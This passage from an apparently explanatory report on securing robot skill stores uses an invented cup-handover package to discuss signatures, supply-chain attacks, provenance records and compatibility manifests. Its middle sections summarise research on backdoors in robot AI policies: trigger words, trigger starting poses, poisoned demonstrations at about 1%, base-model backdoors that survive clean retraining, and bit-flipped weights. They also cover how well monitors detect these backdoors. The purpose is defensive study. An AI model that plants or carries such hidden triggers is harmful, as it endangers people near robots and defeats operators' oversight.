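The Sigstore time is rough because the researchers subtracted the time its command-line tool takes to start, and about 30% of the results then came out at zero. The differences hardly matter, since a thousandth of a second has little effect on a robot that installs one package an hour, and 5,151 bytes is tiny next to the weights of a policy.

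The remaining argument for this approach, its simplicity, is a good one. An engineer can trust a publisher by copying one file into a folder and withdraw that trust by deleting the file. Small operators are more likely to do this correctly than to run their own certificate authority correctly. But the researchers acknowledge that deleting files by hand becomes the weak point with a thousand robots at many sites.

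The stronger reason to keep a local list is that the operator decides which publishers to trust. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes the opposite arrangement for software agents, in which a root platform verifies each publication and issues a signed proof. This saves work for every site, but a mistake or a political decision at the root platform affects all of them. An operator can get most of both benefits by keeping a short local list that includes Sigstore accounts as well as keys.

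### When the signature is genuine and the package is not

Every signature check would have succeeded in the two best-known attacks of this kind. One of them targeted XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and gained the right to change the code. In 2024, this person added a backdoor to versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 that affected sshd, the program administrators use to log in remotely. A Microsoft engineer found it by accident while investigating why logins had become slow. A publisher could attack a robot store in the same way, by releasing good grasping and handover behaviours for two years and then adding a harmful one.

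SolarWinds, by contrast, was an honest publisher. Attackers got into its build system and added malicious code to updates for its Orion software. The company then signed the updates as usual and distributed them to about 18,000 customers.

Both attacks fall outside the gate's guarantees, as the paper states. The gate would have helped only afterwards, by letting an operator remove the publisher's key without waiting for a central authority. For agents, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* rightly concludes that software should treat a skill as untrusted, whoever signed it, until someone has verified what it does.

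### Build statements

A build statement is a signed record of how a build system produced a file, so it could have exposed an attack like the one on SolarWinds. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the statement identifies the build system, the instructions and settings used, and the hashes of the other software included. The usual format comes from in-toto, a standard for signed statements about each step in making software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of protection for the build.

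At SLSA's Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the statement. Someone who uploads a fake cup-handover from a laptop therefore can't produce a signed statement that names the real publisher's code repository. At Level 3, the service must also keep builds apart, so that one build can't influence another or reach the signing secrets.

An attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, showed that malicious packages can have valid build statements. On 11 May 2026, attackers submitted a proposed code change that the project's automated system ran with too much access. Their code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. When the project's release process used the cache, the malicious code stole a login token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. The build statements for these files were valid and named the correct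 repository and release process (SLSA, 2026).

The security company StepSecurity described the provenance statements for the compromised TanStack packages as valid SLSA Level 3 statements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The SLSA project disagrees, saying the build system reached only Level 2 because it did not isolate builds from one another. An operator who wants Level 3 should therefore check how the build service works rather than rely on the label. The SLSA project also points out that people missed a simple warning sign, since both release runs ended in failure but still produced packages.

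An independent party can also rebuild the package from the published source. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) notes that in recent attacks on two large package stores, the distributed file differed from the source code that people had reviewed. A clean rebuild can reveal such a difference. This suits robot packages made of program code, but it is much harder for a learned policy, because repeating the training is expensive and may not produce exactly the same weights.

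### Requiring several signatures

A site can also require signatures from more than one party. Under a k-of-n rule, the gate accepts a package only if at least k of n signatures are valid and come from trusted keys. For cup-handover, the three signers might be the publisher, the robot maker and an independent test laboratory, and any two would be enough.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining each of three signing keys in a given year, independently of the others. If the site accepts a package with any one signature, the chance that the attacker can get a package accepted is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If it requires two signatures, the chance falls to 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The improvement would be smaller if the signers share a build service or login provider, because one break-in could then expose several keys.

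*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* tested 2-of-3 and 3-of-3 rules with the same five attacks and found the same refusal rates as with one signature. This is unsurprising, because none of the five involves a stolen trusted key, the attack that extra signatures are meant to stop. The tests do show that extra signatures add little overhead. Checking three signatures took about two and a half times as long as checking one, and the signature file grew from 457 to 1,200 bytes.

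The published formula counts valid signatures, so the software must also check that they come from different keys. Otherwise, a thief with one key could sign twice. A 2-of-3 rule lets any two parties overrule the third, so an operator who wants a veto must make their own signature compulsory. Requiring all three signatures gives every party a veto, but one lost key can then delay an urgent fix.

Most importantly, each signer has to examine the package. A second signature would have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor only if the second signer had found it. The robot maker and the laboratory should agree in writing on what each will check before signing.

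### Watching for changes and waiting a day

The JavaScript package installer pnpm has a setting that refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one, for example if it lacks a build statement and an earlier release had one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and found that the setting caught 17 of 41 malicious releases. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence of their own.

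The setting also blocked installation of the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. A single release caused 14 of these failures, a genuine security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. A robot store that adopts such a rule should send these cases to a person instead of refusing them automatically.

Waiting worked better. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. Waiting helps only if somebody notices the problem in the meantime, which may take longer in a small robot store than among millions of programmers.

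Waiting also delays fixes. If a new version of cup-handover corrects the one-in-10,000 fault, each day's delay means about five more faulty handovers. The operator could let an urgent fix skip the wait if both the robot maker and the test laboratory have signed it.

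## Tracing the data and models behind a behaviour

A signature identifies the publisher of cup-handover, but the policy learned its movements from demonstrations, practice in simulation and a base model (a general-purpose robot model that another organisation had already trained). Any of these sources can introduce a fault or a backdoor, and nobody can tell from the weights which demonstration led to which movement. A learned policy therefore needs a provenance record, a set of signed statements of who made it, from which data and models, and by which process.

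The record is also useful after something goes wrong. If somebody discovers poisoned demonstrations in a public dataset, a platform can search its records for every package that used the dataset. Without records, it has to ask each publisher, some of whom may not want to answer.

### What the record should contain

The entries below are invented, like the package itself.

| Item | Entry for cup-handover | How an outsider could check it |
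|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 handovers by the publisher's teleoperators (people who steer a robot remotely); 400 from a public dataset, with its version and hash | Compute the hash of the public data; view the private data under a confidentiality agreement |
| Licences | Publisher owns the 2,000; the public dataset allows commercial use | Read the dataset's licence |
| Consent | Forms from 12 teleoperators and 60 people who received cups; a statement from the public dataset's owner | Inspect a sample of the forms |
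| Robots | Four humanoids of one model, with hand type and firmware version | Compare the joint data with the robot's specifications |
| Simulation | 50,000 simulated handovers, with simulator version and settings | Rerun a sample |
| Filtering | Publisher dropped 150 other recordings because of spills or camera faults | View the dropped recordings |
| Base model | Name, version, source and hash | Download it and compute the hash |
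| Training code | Repository, exact version and settings | Repeat the training, at high cost |
| Test results | 1,000 handovers without a dropped cup; test procedure | Repeat the test |
| Final weights | Hash of each file | Compute the hashes |

Even routine filtering of training data affects how a robot behaves. If a publisher deletes every recording in which a person hesitates, the policy will have no examples of how to respond when someone does.

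The people receiving the cups need to consent, as do the teleoperators, because the robot's cameras film the recipients' faces and perhaps their kitchens. If a recipient withdraws consent, the publisher has to know which recordings show that person and which versions of the package used those recordings. Each recording should therefore have an identifier, while people's names stay in the publisher's own files.

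The data, the base model and the finished package can each have a different licence. Licences for motion-capture collections often forbid commercial use, so a publisher may have no right to sell a dance that a robot learned from that data. Licences for models are becoming simpler. The Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models, and NVIDIA will use it for future versions of its GR00T robot models. But a permissive licence on a model does not show that its developer had the right to use the training data.

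### How little bad data it takes

Most of the evidence on poisoned robot data comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) taught an SO-101, a cheap robot arm, to put a Lego brick on a black square. They added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 good ones, linking an invented trigger word to a fixed pose. When the instruction contained the word, the arm moved to the pose and stayed there. A single poisoned demonstration was enough to cut the success rate with the trigger word to 6.7%. Part of that drop came from the word itself, since even the unpoisoned model succeeded only 27.8% of the time when the instruction included it.

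*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of arm, with five tasks and five models. The trigger was a slightly unusual starting position, so bystanders had no strange object or word to notice. An attacker would have to get the arm into that position, which the researchers suggest a maintenance technician could do.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, attempted something harder, making the robot ignore its instruction whenever a particular object was in view and instead pick up that object and place it on a plate. They tested this on four models in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and on a real arm.

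| Study | Robot or simulator | Data altered | Success of the hidden behaviour | Normal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101 arm | 3 of 323 demonstrations | Robot failed its task in all 90 triggered trials | Stayed near 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101 arm | 10% | Robot failed its task in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials | Fell by at most 3.7 percentage points |
| Huang and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | 1% | Robot completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials | Fell by 3.8 points on average |
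| Huang and colleagues | AgileX PiPER arm | 2 of about 200 demonstrations per task | Robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) | 60%, against 62.5% for a clean model |

The attacks by Bühler and Schutera and by Guo and colleagues required only adding data, whereas Huang and colleagues also controlled the training. This control made a large difference. When they tested an older attack, GoBA, with the same 1% of altered data, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 8% to 17% of simulated trials, depending on the model, but failed its proper task in 73% to 94%. A stranger who slips recordings into a public dataset will therefore find it much easier to make a robot fail than to make it do something specific. A malicious publisher, who controls both the data and the training, could do either. Failure can also be dangerous, if the robot freezes or lets go while holding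 hot tea.

For cup-handover, a single contributor who supplied 24 of the 400 public recordings would account for 1% of the 2,400 real demonstrations.

Bühler and Schutera leave open whether their attack would work on much larger datasets, such as the community dataset for LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning software. That dataset contained 22,900 recordings, so poisoning 1% of it would take about 230. They also cite research on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise models of very different sizes. If robot models behave the same way, collecting more good data will not weaken the attack. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, already claims that sparse mislabelled recordings are enough to hijack a policy trained on a massive dataset, but it bases this on GoBA, whose weak results at 1% are a reason for caution.

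### Backdoors in base models and stored weights

A publisher who collects only clean demonstrations can still distribute a backdoor if the base model already contains one. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in base models, then trained the models further on clean data, as an ordinary user would. After this training, one of the models completed 92% to 98% of its normal tasks in LIBERO, depending on the type of task, but at most 5.4% when the trigger was in view. The attack's overall score, which also takes normal performance into account, was 95.3%.

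On a real Franka arm, the same score was 79.8%. That result is less convincing because the arm succeeded in only about 28% of its tasks even without the trigger. Success fell to about 5% with the trigger present.

Clean training weakens some backdoors. An earlier attack that Zhou and colleagues tested in the same way scored only 31.7% in LIBERO after it. Their own attack survived because they hid it in parts of the model that further training barely changes. Publishers therefore shouldn't count on their own training to clean up a base model from an unknown source.

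The record should identify the base model by its hash as well as its name, since many altered copies can share a name. A matching hash shows only that the publisher used the stated file. If the original developer planted a backdoor in that file, the hash will still match, but the platform can at least use the hash to find every package built on the model.

*FlipVLA* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing selected bits in the stored weights, without access to the training data or process. The record of the training would still be accurate, but the policy would be harmful. The record therefore also needs a hash of the final weights, which the robot should check each time it loads the policy. This check does not detect changes made to the robot's memory after loading.

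### Looking for a backdoor

Reviewers can start with the demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera's lasted 15 seconds each. At that length, one person could watch all 400 public recordings behind cup-handover in 100 minutes, while the 22,900 in the LeRobot community dataset would take about 95 hours. A reviewer would notice a strange word in the instruction or a motionless arm, but might miss a robot neatly picking up the wrong object unless they also read the instruction. Software should also compare the recorded commands with the arm's actual movement, because an attacker can alter the commands without changing the video.

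Automatic tools for finding bad demonstrations give uneven results. *IF-CPS* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how much they contributed to a controller's faults. On simple simulated control tasks, its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad demonstration ranks above a randomly chosen good one, ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to a perfect 1.00. At least 5% of the demonstrations in these tests were bad, so a backdoor that needs only 1% could be harder to find.

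Another approach is to watch the policy while it runs. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector that learns what a model's internal activity looks like in normal runs and raises an alarm when the activity departs from it. The researchers tested it in simulation against three attacks, on tasks it had not seen before:

| Effect of the attack | Triggered runs caught | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
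| Robot fails its task | 100% | 0.57% |
| Robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83% | 8.57% |
| Robot opens its gripper | 74% | 0% |

Two of the ten rival detectors also caught every run in which the robot simply failed. None of the ten caught more than 43% of the runs with a substituted goal, and the one that reached 43% also wrongly flagged 43% of normal runs. The best rival caught 26% of the runs with the gripper attack.

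These figures for unfamiliar tasks depend on setting up one half of the detector with a confirmed backdoor incident on a familiar task. An operator may not have such an incident, since the backdoor must already have been triggered once. The other half needs no incident, but it caught only 15% of the gripper attacks on unfamiliar tasks.

Cup-handover would be easier to monitor because it always performs the same task. On familiar tasks, the complete detector caught at least 95% of triggered runs and wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 1.6% of normal ones. At 48,000 handovers a day, that would mean roughly 290 to 770 false alarms. A real alarm can also come too late. The detector took an average of two to six of the model's decisions to flag the gripper attack, and by then the cup might already be falling.

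Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger is even harder. Guo and colleagues tried pruning the model, compressing the camera images and applying a defence designed for vision-language models, but the hidden behaviour still worked at least 86% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained one of their models for 5,000 more steps on clean data, which lowered the success rate of the hidden task only from 86.4% to 73.4%.

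*TMT* reports much better results from retraining backdoored policies to act the same way with and without the trigger. Success in triggered runs rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. But the retraining requires showing the policy the trigger, so a platform can use the method only after somebody has discovered the trigger.

### Signed models and lists of ingredients

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to sign AI models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with industry partners. The signing software hashes every file in the model and lists each hash with its file path, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The developer then signs the list. The method works for models of any format or size, and developers can sign with Sigstore,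 certificates or ordinary key pairs.

A publisher's signature on cup-handover covers the whole package. The developer of the base model can also sign that model, so the publisher can check the file before training begins. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025.

OpenSSF also worked with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. This saves developers work, but the signature can't reveal changes made before the upload. If developers sign a model at the end of training instead, users can detect any changes made after that point.

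A model's bill of materials lists the datasets, base models and software that went into it, which its signature does not. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the developer ralphbean, distinguishes the bill of materials from the signature and the build statement. All three can use the in-toto format, so a robot store could check them with much the same software.

SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for bills of materials, can describe models and datasets. Croissant, a format for describing datasets developed by the industry group MLCommons, covers licences, file hashes and the structure of the data. An extension covers details such as how people collected the data and whether it contains personal information. A robot store would still have to decide which entries to make compulsory, because a formally valid description can leave out most of what a reviewer wants to know.

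### An unaltered record can still be false

If the publisher of cup-handover took 400 recordings from somebody else's website and listed them as its own, the record's signature would still be valid. The signature shows only that the record is unaltered, so checking whether the record is true requires outside evidence.

Attested training can supply some of that evidence. The publisher trains the policy inside a protected area of a processor, which is meant to keep out even the computer's owner. The hardware computes a hash of the training program, and the program computes a hash of each data file it reads and of the finished weights. The hardware then uses a key that the chip maker built in to sign a statement linking these hashes. A platform that trusts the chip maker can verify that this program produced these weights from these files.

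The guarantee covers only what happens inside the processor. A poisoned demonstration has a hash like any other file, and the hardware can't verify that the person in a video gave consent. If the publisher started from a base model without a similar statement, the evidence goes back no further than that model. Researchers have also broken into such protected areas several times.

A dataset's owner can sometimes catch a publisher who leaves the dataset out of the record. Guo and colleagues turned their backdoor into a watermark by adding demonstrations that teach a recognisable response to an unusual starting position. Models trained on the marked data gave the expected response about 97% of the time on average across five datasets. The owner could therefore test a suspicious policy without access to its training files. However, a watermark can't show that a record is complete, because most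 datasets aren't watermarked. The watermark is also a deliberate backdoor, so the owner should choose a harmless response and tell legitimate users about it.

A person needs to check the remaining entries. For a grade 3 package such as cup-handover, the test laboratory could inspect the consent forms, view the private demonstrations and repeat some of the tests. It should then sign a statement of exactly what it examined, so that nobody mistakes a check of 20 forms for a check of all 72.

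### How many skills have a record?

*A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) covered research up to July 2026 and found no accepted standard for signing, attesting or auditing where a robot skill came from. It describes the skills on Unitree's store as sealed packages with vendor certification but no provenance record. It also quotes a vendor promise that "every skill is scanned, tested, and verified", which a buyer cannot confirm without the test records.

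The survey proposes a measure called the provenance check:

provenance share = skills with a verifiable origin, a training-data statement and a repeatable test ÷ all skills listed

A skill counts only if it has a verifiable origin, a data statement and a repeatable test. If a store lists 200 skills, of which 160 have a verifiable origin, 60 a data statement and 30 a repeatable test, the share that counts can't exceed 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. It could be zero if no skill has all three. Jena and colleagues believe that current stores are far below the target, but they have not measured any.

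The measure would be easy for a store to publish, but it has two weaknesses. A data statement counts whether or not it is true, so a store could score 100% with false statements. The measure also gives a recorded nod the same weight as cup-handover. Operators would get a better idea of their exposure if the store published a separate share for each risk grade and weighted each package by the number of robots that have installed it.

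Parts of a standard already exist. OMS can protect a policy's weights, although the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) lists further standardisation as a future direction for model signing. The signature file in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* covers whole robot packages but has no entry for training data. A store can combine these tools with its own list of compulsory entries without waiting for other robot makers to agree. If it uses a common format such as in-toto, publishers can reuse most of the record when they submit the same package elsewhere.

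## Checking that a package fits the robot

An authentic, well-documented copy of cup-handover can still be wrong for the robot that downloads it, for example because the robot has a longer arm.

Most robot software checks little more than data types. If one module sends a position as three numbers and another accepts three numbers, the software connects them. But the numbers are useless without a coordinate frame, which specifies the point and directions they are measured from. *ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a target one metre in front of the robot's base. The receiving module expected positions measured from a camera, which was 0.5 metres in front of the base, 0.2 metres to the side and turned 90 degrees. Measured from the camera, the target was at (−0.2, −0.5). A module that read the original (1, 0) as a camera measurement would miss the target by √(1.2²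 + 0.5²), or 1.3 metres. Such mistakes are common. PhysFrame, an earlier tool, found 190 in 180 public projects.

Other differences also leave the data types unchanged. A person's hand moving at half a metre a second travels less than 2 cm between camera frames at 30 frames a second, but 10 cm at five frames a second. A policy that learned to feel the person's pull through a force sensor in the wrist can't rely on a pressure sensor in the fingertips, because its readings mean something different. A half-kilogram cup held 60 cm from the shoulder adds about 3 newton-metres of torque, which the arm has to supply and the balance controller has to offset. A slower computer may choose each movement too late, and new firmware may change how the motors respond to the same command.

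### A manifest for cup-handover

Qin and colleagues propose that each package carry a contract, a machine-readable description in six parts. They are the team behind AEROS, and the contract supplies much of the detail that its package format left open. An illustrative manifest for cup-handover might look like this:

```yaml
package: cup-handover

signature:            # what goes in and what comes out
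  input: cup position in metres, frame base_link
  output: cup_released (true or false)
  time_limit_s: 30

behaviour:            # what must hold before, during and after
  before: [hand_empty, person_within_1_m]
  during: [cup_upright, hand_speed_below_0.5_m_per_s]
  after: [person_holds_cup, arm_retracted]

resources:            # what the robot must supply
  robot: model A, hardware revision 2, firmware 3.2 or later
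  sensors: [head_depth_camera_30_hz, wrist_force_sensor]
  payload_kg: 0.5
  compute: 4 CPU cores, no GPU
  exclusive_use: [right_arm, right_hand]

permissions:          # what the operator must allow
  touch_people: hand only, at most 15 newtons
  camera: live images only
  network: none

recovery:             # what happens after a failure
  retry: once, same grasp
  safe_state: stand still and keep hold of the cup
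  call_a_person_after: 2 failures

version:              # how it relates to other software
  number: 1.4.0
  needs: [arm_driver 3.0 or later]
```

"Signature" here means the package's inputs and outputs, not a digital signature. The safe state is a condition the robot can enter and hold without endangering anyone. Switching off the motors would not be a safe state for a humanoid holding hot tea.

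The line naming the robot is an addition to Qin and colleagues' contract. They describe what a module exchanges with the rest of the system but leave out the shape of the robot's body, so that one contract can serve several robots.

One of the researchers, who had not helped design the checker, wrote a complete manifest for a precision grasp in 24 minutes. This was a single session by a member of the project, so an outside publisher might need longer. One of the hardest decisions was whether to put a limit under resources or permissions.

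The checker relies on publishers to fill in the manifest truthfully. If a manifest lists an arm's top speed as 0.5 m per second when the arm actually reaches 2 m per second, the package will still pass every check in this section. The platform therefore has to measure the speed itself, and the robot has to enforce the permissions while the package runs.

### When to check

The install gate should run the first check after it verifies the digital signature. It confirms that the robot has the sensors, motors, computing power and other software that cup-handover needs, that the operator allows every permission on the list, and that no required field is missing. It also refuses the package if another installed package has claimed exclusive use of the same part.

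That last rule is too strict for a robot that gets its behaviours from a store. Taken literally, it would stop an operator from installing both cup-handover and a friendly wave, because both use the right arm. The robot only needs to prevent them from using the arm at the same time. ROS 2, the current version of a widely used framework for connecting robot software, already has a component that does this. When Qin and colleagues loaded two controllers that claimed the same joint, the component activated the first and blocked the second.

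The second check runs at invocation, each time the robot is about to start the package. The software tests current conditions, such as whether the hand is empty and whether the camera is delivering 30 frames a second. A package that was suitable at installation can fail this check an hour later because someone has covered the camera.

A composition check covers packages that work together. If a navigation package brings the robot to the person and cup-handover takes over, the navigation package must supply the position in the coordinate frame that cup-handover expects and leave the robot within a metre of the person. The check must also cover the whole sequence, because three packages that may each take 30 seconds can pass every pairwise check and still exceed a 60-second limit on the task.

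The fourth check compares a new version of a package with the old one and with every package that uses it. The possible results of each of the four checks are to accept, accept with conditions, reject, or require a review or changes to other packages.

### When two packages want the same arm

Qin and colleagues used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to show what happens without such checks. When a single program commanded the robot to drive forward, it covered 0.37 to 0.77 metres in four seconds. When a second program sent its own speed commands at the same time, the robot covered only 0.02 to 0.08 metres and turned by up to 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees. The resulting movement matched neither program's commands. A humanoid receiving commands from both cup-handover and a dance package could move its arm in a way that neither publisher had tested.

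Exclusive claims prevent this only if they cover everything the packages share. Cup-handover claims the right arm, so its claim would not conflict with that of a package that waves the left arm. But on a humanoid, both movements shift the centre of mass, and the same legs must correct for both. Operators should therefore treat balance as a shared resource too. The simplest rule is that no other package may move the body during a handover, even if this makes the robot look a little stiff.

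### An upgrade with the same inputs

Suppose the publisher of cup-handover replaces its policy with a larger one. The new version still takes a cup position and returns true or false, so a check of data types finds no difference. But it needs a GPU with 4 GB of memory, and it tries up to three different grasps, whereas version 1.4 repeated a failed grasp once.

The upgrade check compares the two manifests part by part. Because the resource requirements have changed, it has to check each robot again. If 600 of the 1,000 robots have a suitable GPU, the other 400 must stay on version 1.4, and the publisher has to keep fixing both versions. The operator also can't raise the minimum version at the install gate for the whole fleet, because those 400 robots couldn't then reinstall the only version they can run.

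The change in recovery is easier to overlook. If each attempt takes 6 seconds, version 1.4 stops trying after at most 12 seconds and the new version after at most 24. Suppose the navigation package waits 15 seconds for a handover and then moves the robot to its next job. This worked with version 1.4, but with the new version the robot may set off while its hand is still reaching towards someone.

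Comparing the manifests shows that the retry rule has changed, but it won't reveal that collision, because the 15-second wait may not appear in either one. Under the scheme in *ECM Contracts*, the changed rule requires retesting every combination that includes the package. If the new version had also asked to store camera images, the operator would have had to approve the extra permission.

### How many real faults the checks catch

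Qin and colleagues tested their checker on bugs that other developers had documented. Of these, 32 came from ROBUST, a collection of 221 bugs in seven robot systems that use the original ROS, and 16 came from ROS 2. The researchers first froze the checker's code so that they could not adjust it to fit the answers, then reconstructed the contracts from each module's published interface. A bug counted as predicted only if the checker flagged the combination and identified the right part of the contract as the problem.

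The full checker predicted 10 of the 32 bugs (31%) and 10 of the 16 (62%). Checking data types, with or without the settings for message delivery, caught at most 2 of the 32 and 3 of the 16. Checking version numbers alone caught none of the 32 and 3 of the 16. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the full checker are wide (18% to 49% for the 32 bugs and 39% to 82% for the 16).

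| Part of the contract | Bugs predicted, ROBUST | Bugs predicted, ROS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 6 of 18 | 5 of 7 |
| Resources | No cases | 2 of 4 |
| Signature | 4 of 14 | 0 of 5 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
| Recovery | No cases | 0 of 2 |
| Permissions | No cases | No cases |

Some bugs count under two parts, so the columns add up to more than 32 and 16.

The version and resource predictions contributed most of the improvement. The successful version predictions involved a changed item that another module still relied on by name, such as a renamed message channel or a removed service. Both successful resource predictions involved two programs claiming the same motors, which none of the simpler checks detected. The three behaviour predictions added nothing, because they concerned message settings that ROS 2 already compares when it connects two modules.

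The researchers include permissions and recovery because safety standards call for such information, but they acknowledge that the bug collections don't show the value of either. For cup-handover, these may be the two most important parts, since they cover how hard the robot may press on a person and what it does with the tea after a failure.

The checker raised no false alarms on 16 control cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers made each control by removing the exact mismatch that the checker looks for. In a harder test, they gave it six real combinations that developers had since repaired. It accepted five and wrongly flagged the sixth because it matched the name of a changed function but couldn't detect that the other module had been adapted to the change.

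Another weakness is that the researchers knew about the bugs when they wrote the contracts. To check for bias, they had an AI agent rebuild the relevant entries from public sources without telling it what had gone wrong. The agent's work supported 20 successes and led the researchers to correct three other cases, which lowered the ROS 2 result from 71% to 62%.

The bugs the check misses matter more to an operator than the exact percentage it catches. The researchers classed 92 of the 221 ROBUST bugs as relevant to integration, then kept only 32, setting the rest aside as faults in building the software, in its internal logic or in firmware. The ten bugs the check caught are 11% of the 92. A robot that passes the check has therefore avoided some known kinds of mismatch, but many others remain possible.

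A few of the missed bugs depended on how far a joint could turn or how an arm's joints were connected, which the modules' interfaces did not describe. A robot store can't leave these details out, because they are among the main ways robot bodies differ. The manifest could include the arm lengths and joint ranges that the package assumes. The platform could then replay the hand positions from the demonstrations on a digital model of the new robot to find any that the robot can't reach.

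The checker also works only with ROS. The researchers note that a vision-language-action model exchanges arrays of numbers rather than named message types, so checking one would require new rules. Many packages in robot stores may be models of this kind.

### Moving a behaviour to another robot

It is hard to establish which robots UniStore supports. CnTechPost, relying on the store's website, named only the G1. PulseAugur's *Unitree launches UniStore, the first app store for humanoid robot motion packages* quotes a Pandaily launch report in which owners could install the 24 available apps on the G1, H1, B2 and Go2. Jena and colleagues listed the same four models in August and described the store as advertising a single skill that runs on all of them.

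The reports may be compatible if the store serves four models but each app supports only some. Assuming that every app runs on every model would be unwise. The G1 and H1 are humanoids, while the B2 and Go2 have four legs, so a table of joint angles for the Charleston on a humanoid can't simply be played on a four-legged robot. Each app's own entry is a better guide to which models it supports. For example, according to Liao, the Bruce Lee action in the December 2025 beta was compatible with two models, the G1-Edu and the G1-Edu+.

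Even these names can be misleading. Hugging Face's *Unitree G1*, a guide for developers, covers versions of the G1 with 23 and 29 joints. In September 2026 Unitree launched the G1+, which has two additional neck joints, new cameras and 43% higher maximum arm torque, according to TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026). There is also a G1+ EDU, which is presumably a different robot from the G1-Edu+ on the beta's list nine months earlier.

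A mistake over the name could have physical effects. If a package sets torque as a percentage of the maximum, the same command could make a G1+'s arm push up to 43% harder than a G1's. If it sends 29 joint angles to a robot with 23 joints, badly written software might drop the wrong six and send a wrist command to an elbow. The manifest should therefore give the exact hardware revision and refer to each joint by name. The install gate should compare these with what the robot reports, since the operator may not know which version they have.

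One policy can control very different bodies if its training covered them. Jena and colleagues describe CrossFormer, a model trained on 900,000 recordings from 20 kinds of robot, including arms, wheeled robots and drones, which performed as well as policies built for each robot. Another method, Mirage, edits the camera image to show the robot the policy was trained on instead of the one it is controlling. Cup-handover was trained on a single model of humanoid, so CrossFormer's results are weak evidence of how it would perform on another.

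Jena and colleagues propose measuring the loss directly:

transfer drop = success rate on the training robot − success rate on the new robot

The task and the amount of training or practice must be the same for both. The survey gives no measured value for any package in a store, and it treats what a skill must do to qualify for a new body as unsolved.

Even a small drop in success rate would matter in a large fleet. Suppose cup-handover succeeds in 99.9% of handovers on the original robot and 95.9% on a new model. If 100 of the 1,000 robots are the new model, they perform 4,800 handovers a day, and the drop would add 192 failures. Until somebody has measured the drop, a platform should list the package only for the robot the publisher tested it on and treat a version for any other body as a new package.

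### Version numbers for retrained policies

Software publishers often use three-part version numbers, such as 1.4.2, and usually follow a convention called semantic versioning. The first number goes up when a release may break other software, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs. *ECM Contracts* applies the same idea to the whole contract. A bug-fix release must not change any of the six parts, and a feature release must not need more resources. Anything that could invalidate an existing combination or approval requires a new first number. The GPU version of cup-handover should therefore be 2.0.0, although a publisher who looked only at its inputs and outputs might have called it 1.5.0 or even 1.4.1.

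This scheme can miss changes caused by retraining. Suppose the publisher corrects a fault in version 1.4 by adding 200 demonstrations and training the policy again. The manifest stays the same, so the rules allow the name 1.4.1. But the training may have altered millions of weights, and the arm might now approach its target from the other side. A checker that compares manifests will not detect this.

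The hash of the weights shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Qin and colleagues had a similar problem with interfaces. An early version of their checker reported a fault whenever an interface's hash changed but the first number of its version did not. People who judged the same cases from the interfaces alone did not reach the same verdicts, so the researchers dropped the rule.

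A better approach is to set measurable limits on movement in the manifest and number retrained versions by whether they stay within them. Cup-handover's manifest limits hand speed to below 0.5 metres a second. If the retrained policy reaches 0.7, the moving arm carries about twice as much kinetic energy, because (0.7 ÷ 0.5)² is 1.96, and the first part of the version number should change. If every measurement stays within its limit, changing the second part is enough. New weights should never count as just a bug fix, and each set needs its own round of tests.

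The three-part number should be used only to describe compatibility. The hash of the weights, described earlier, is better suited to identifying the file, and the separate whole number that only goes up, also described earlier, is better suited to preventing downgrades.

Other packages often accept a range of versions, such as "1.4 or later, but below 2.0". A robot following this rule would accept a retrained version 1.5 without anyone's approval. That is convenient for a recorded nod, but for a grade 3 package such as cup-handover, the operator should approve exact hashes, even though somebody then has to approve every urgent fix.

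## Testing a package and releasing it in stages

A manifest that matches the robot shows that cup-handover can run, but somebody has to run the package to find out whether it hands people their tea safely. The cheapest and safest tests should come first: an automatic scan of the code, then simulation, then supervised trials on a real robot, then a release to a few robots, and finally the whole fleet. A package that fails at any point should go back to its publisher before it gets near more people.

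### Scanning the code

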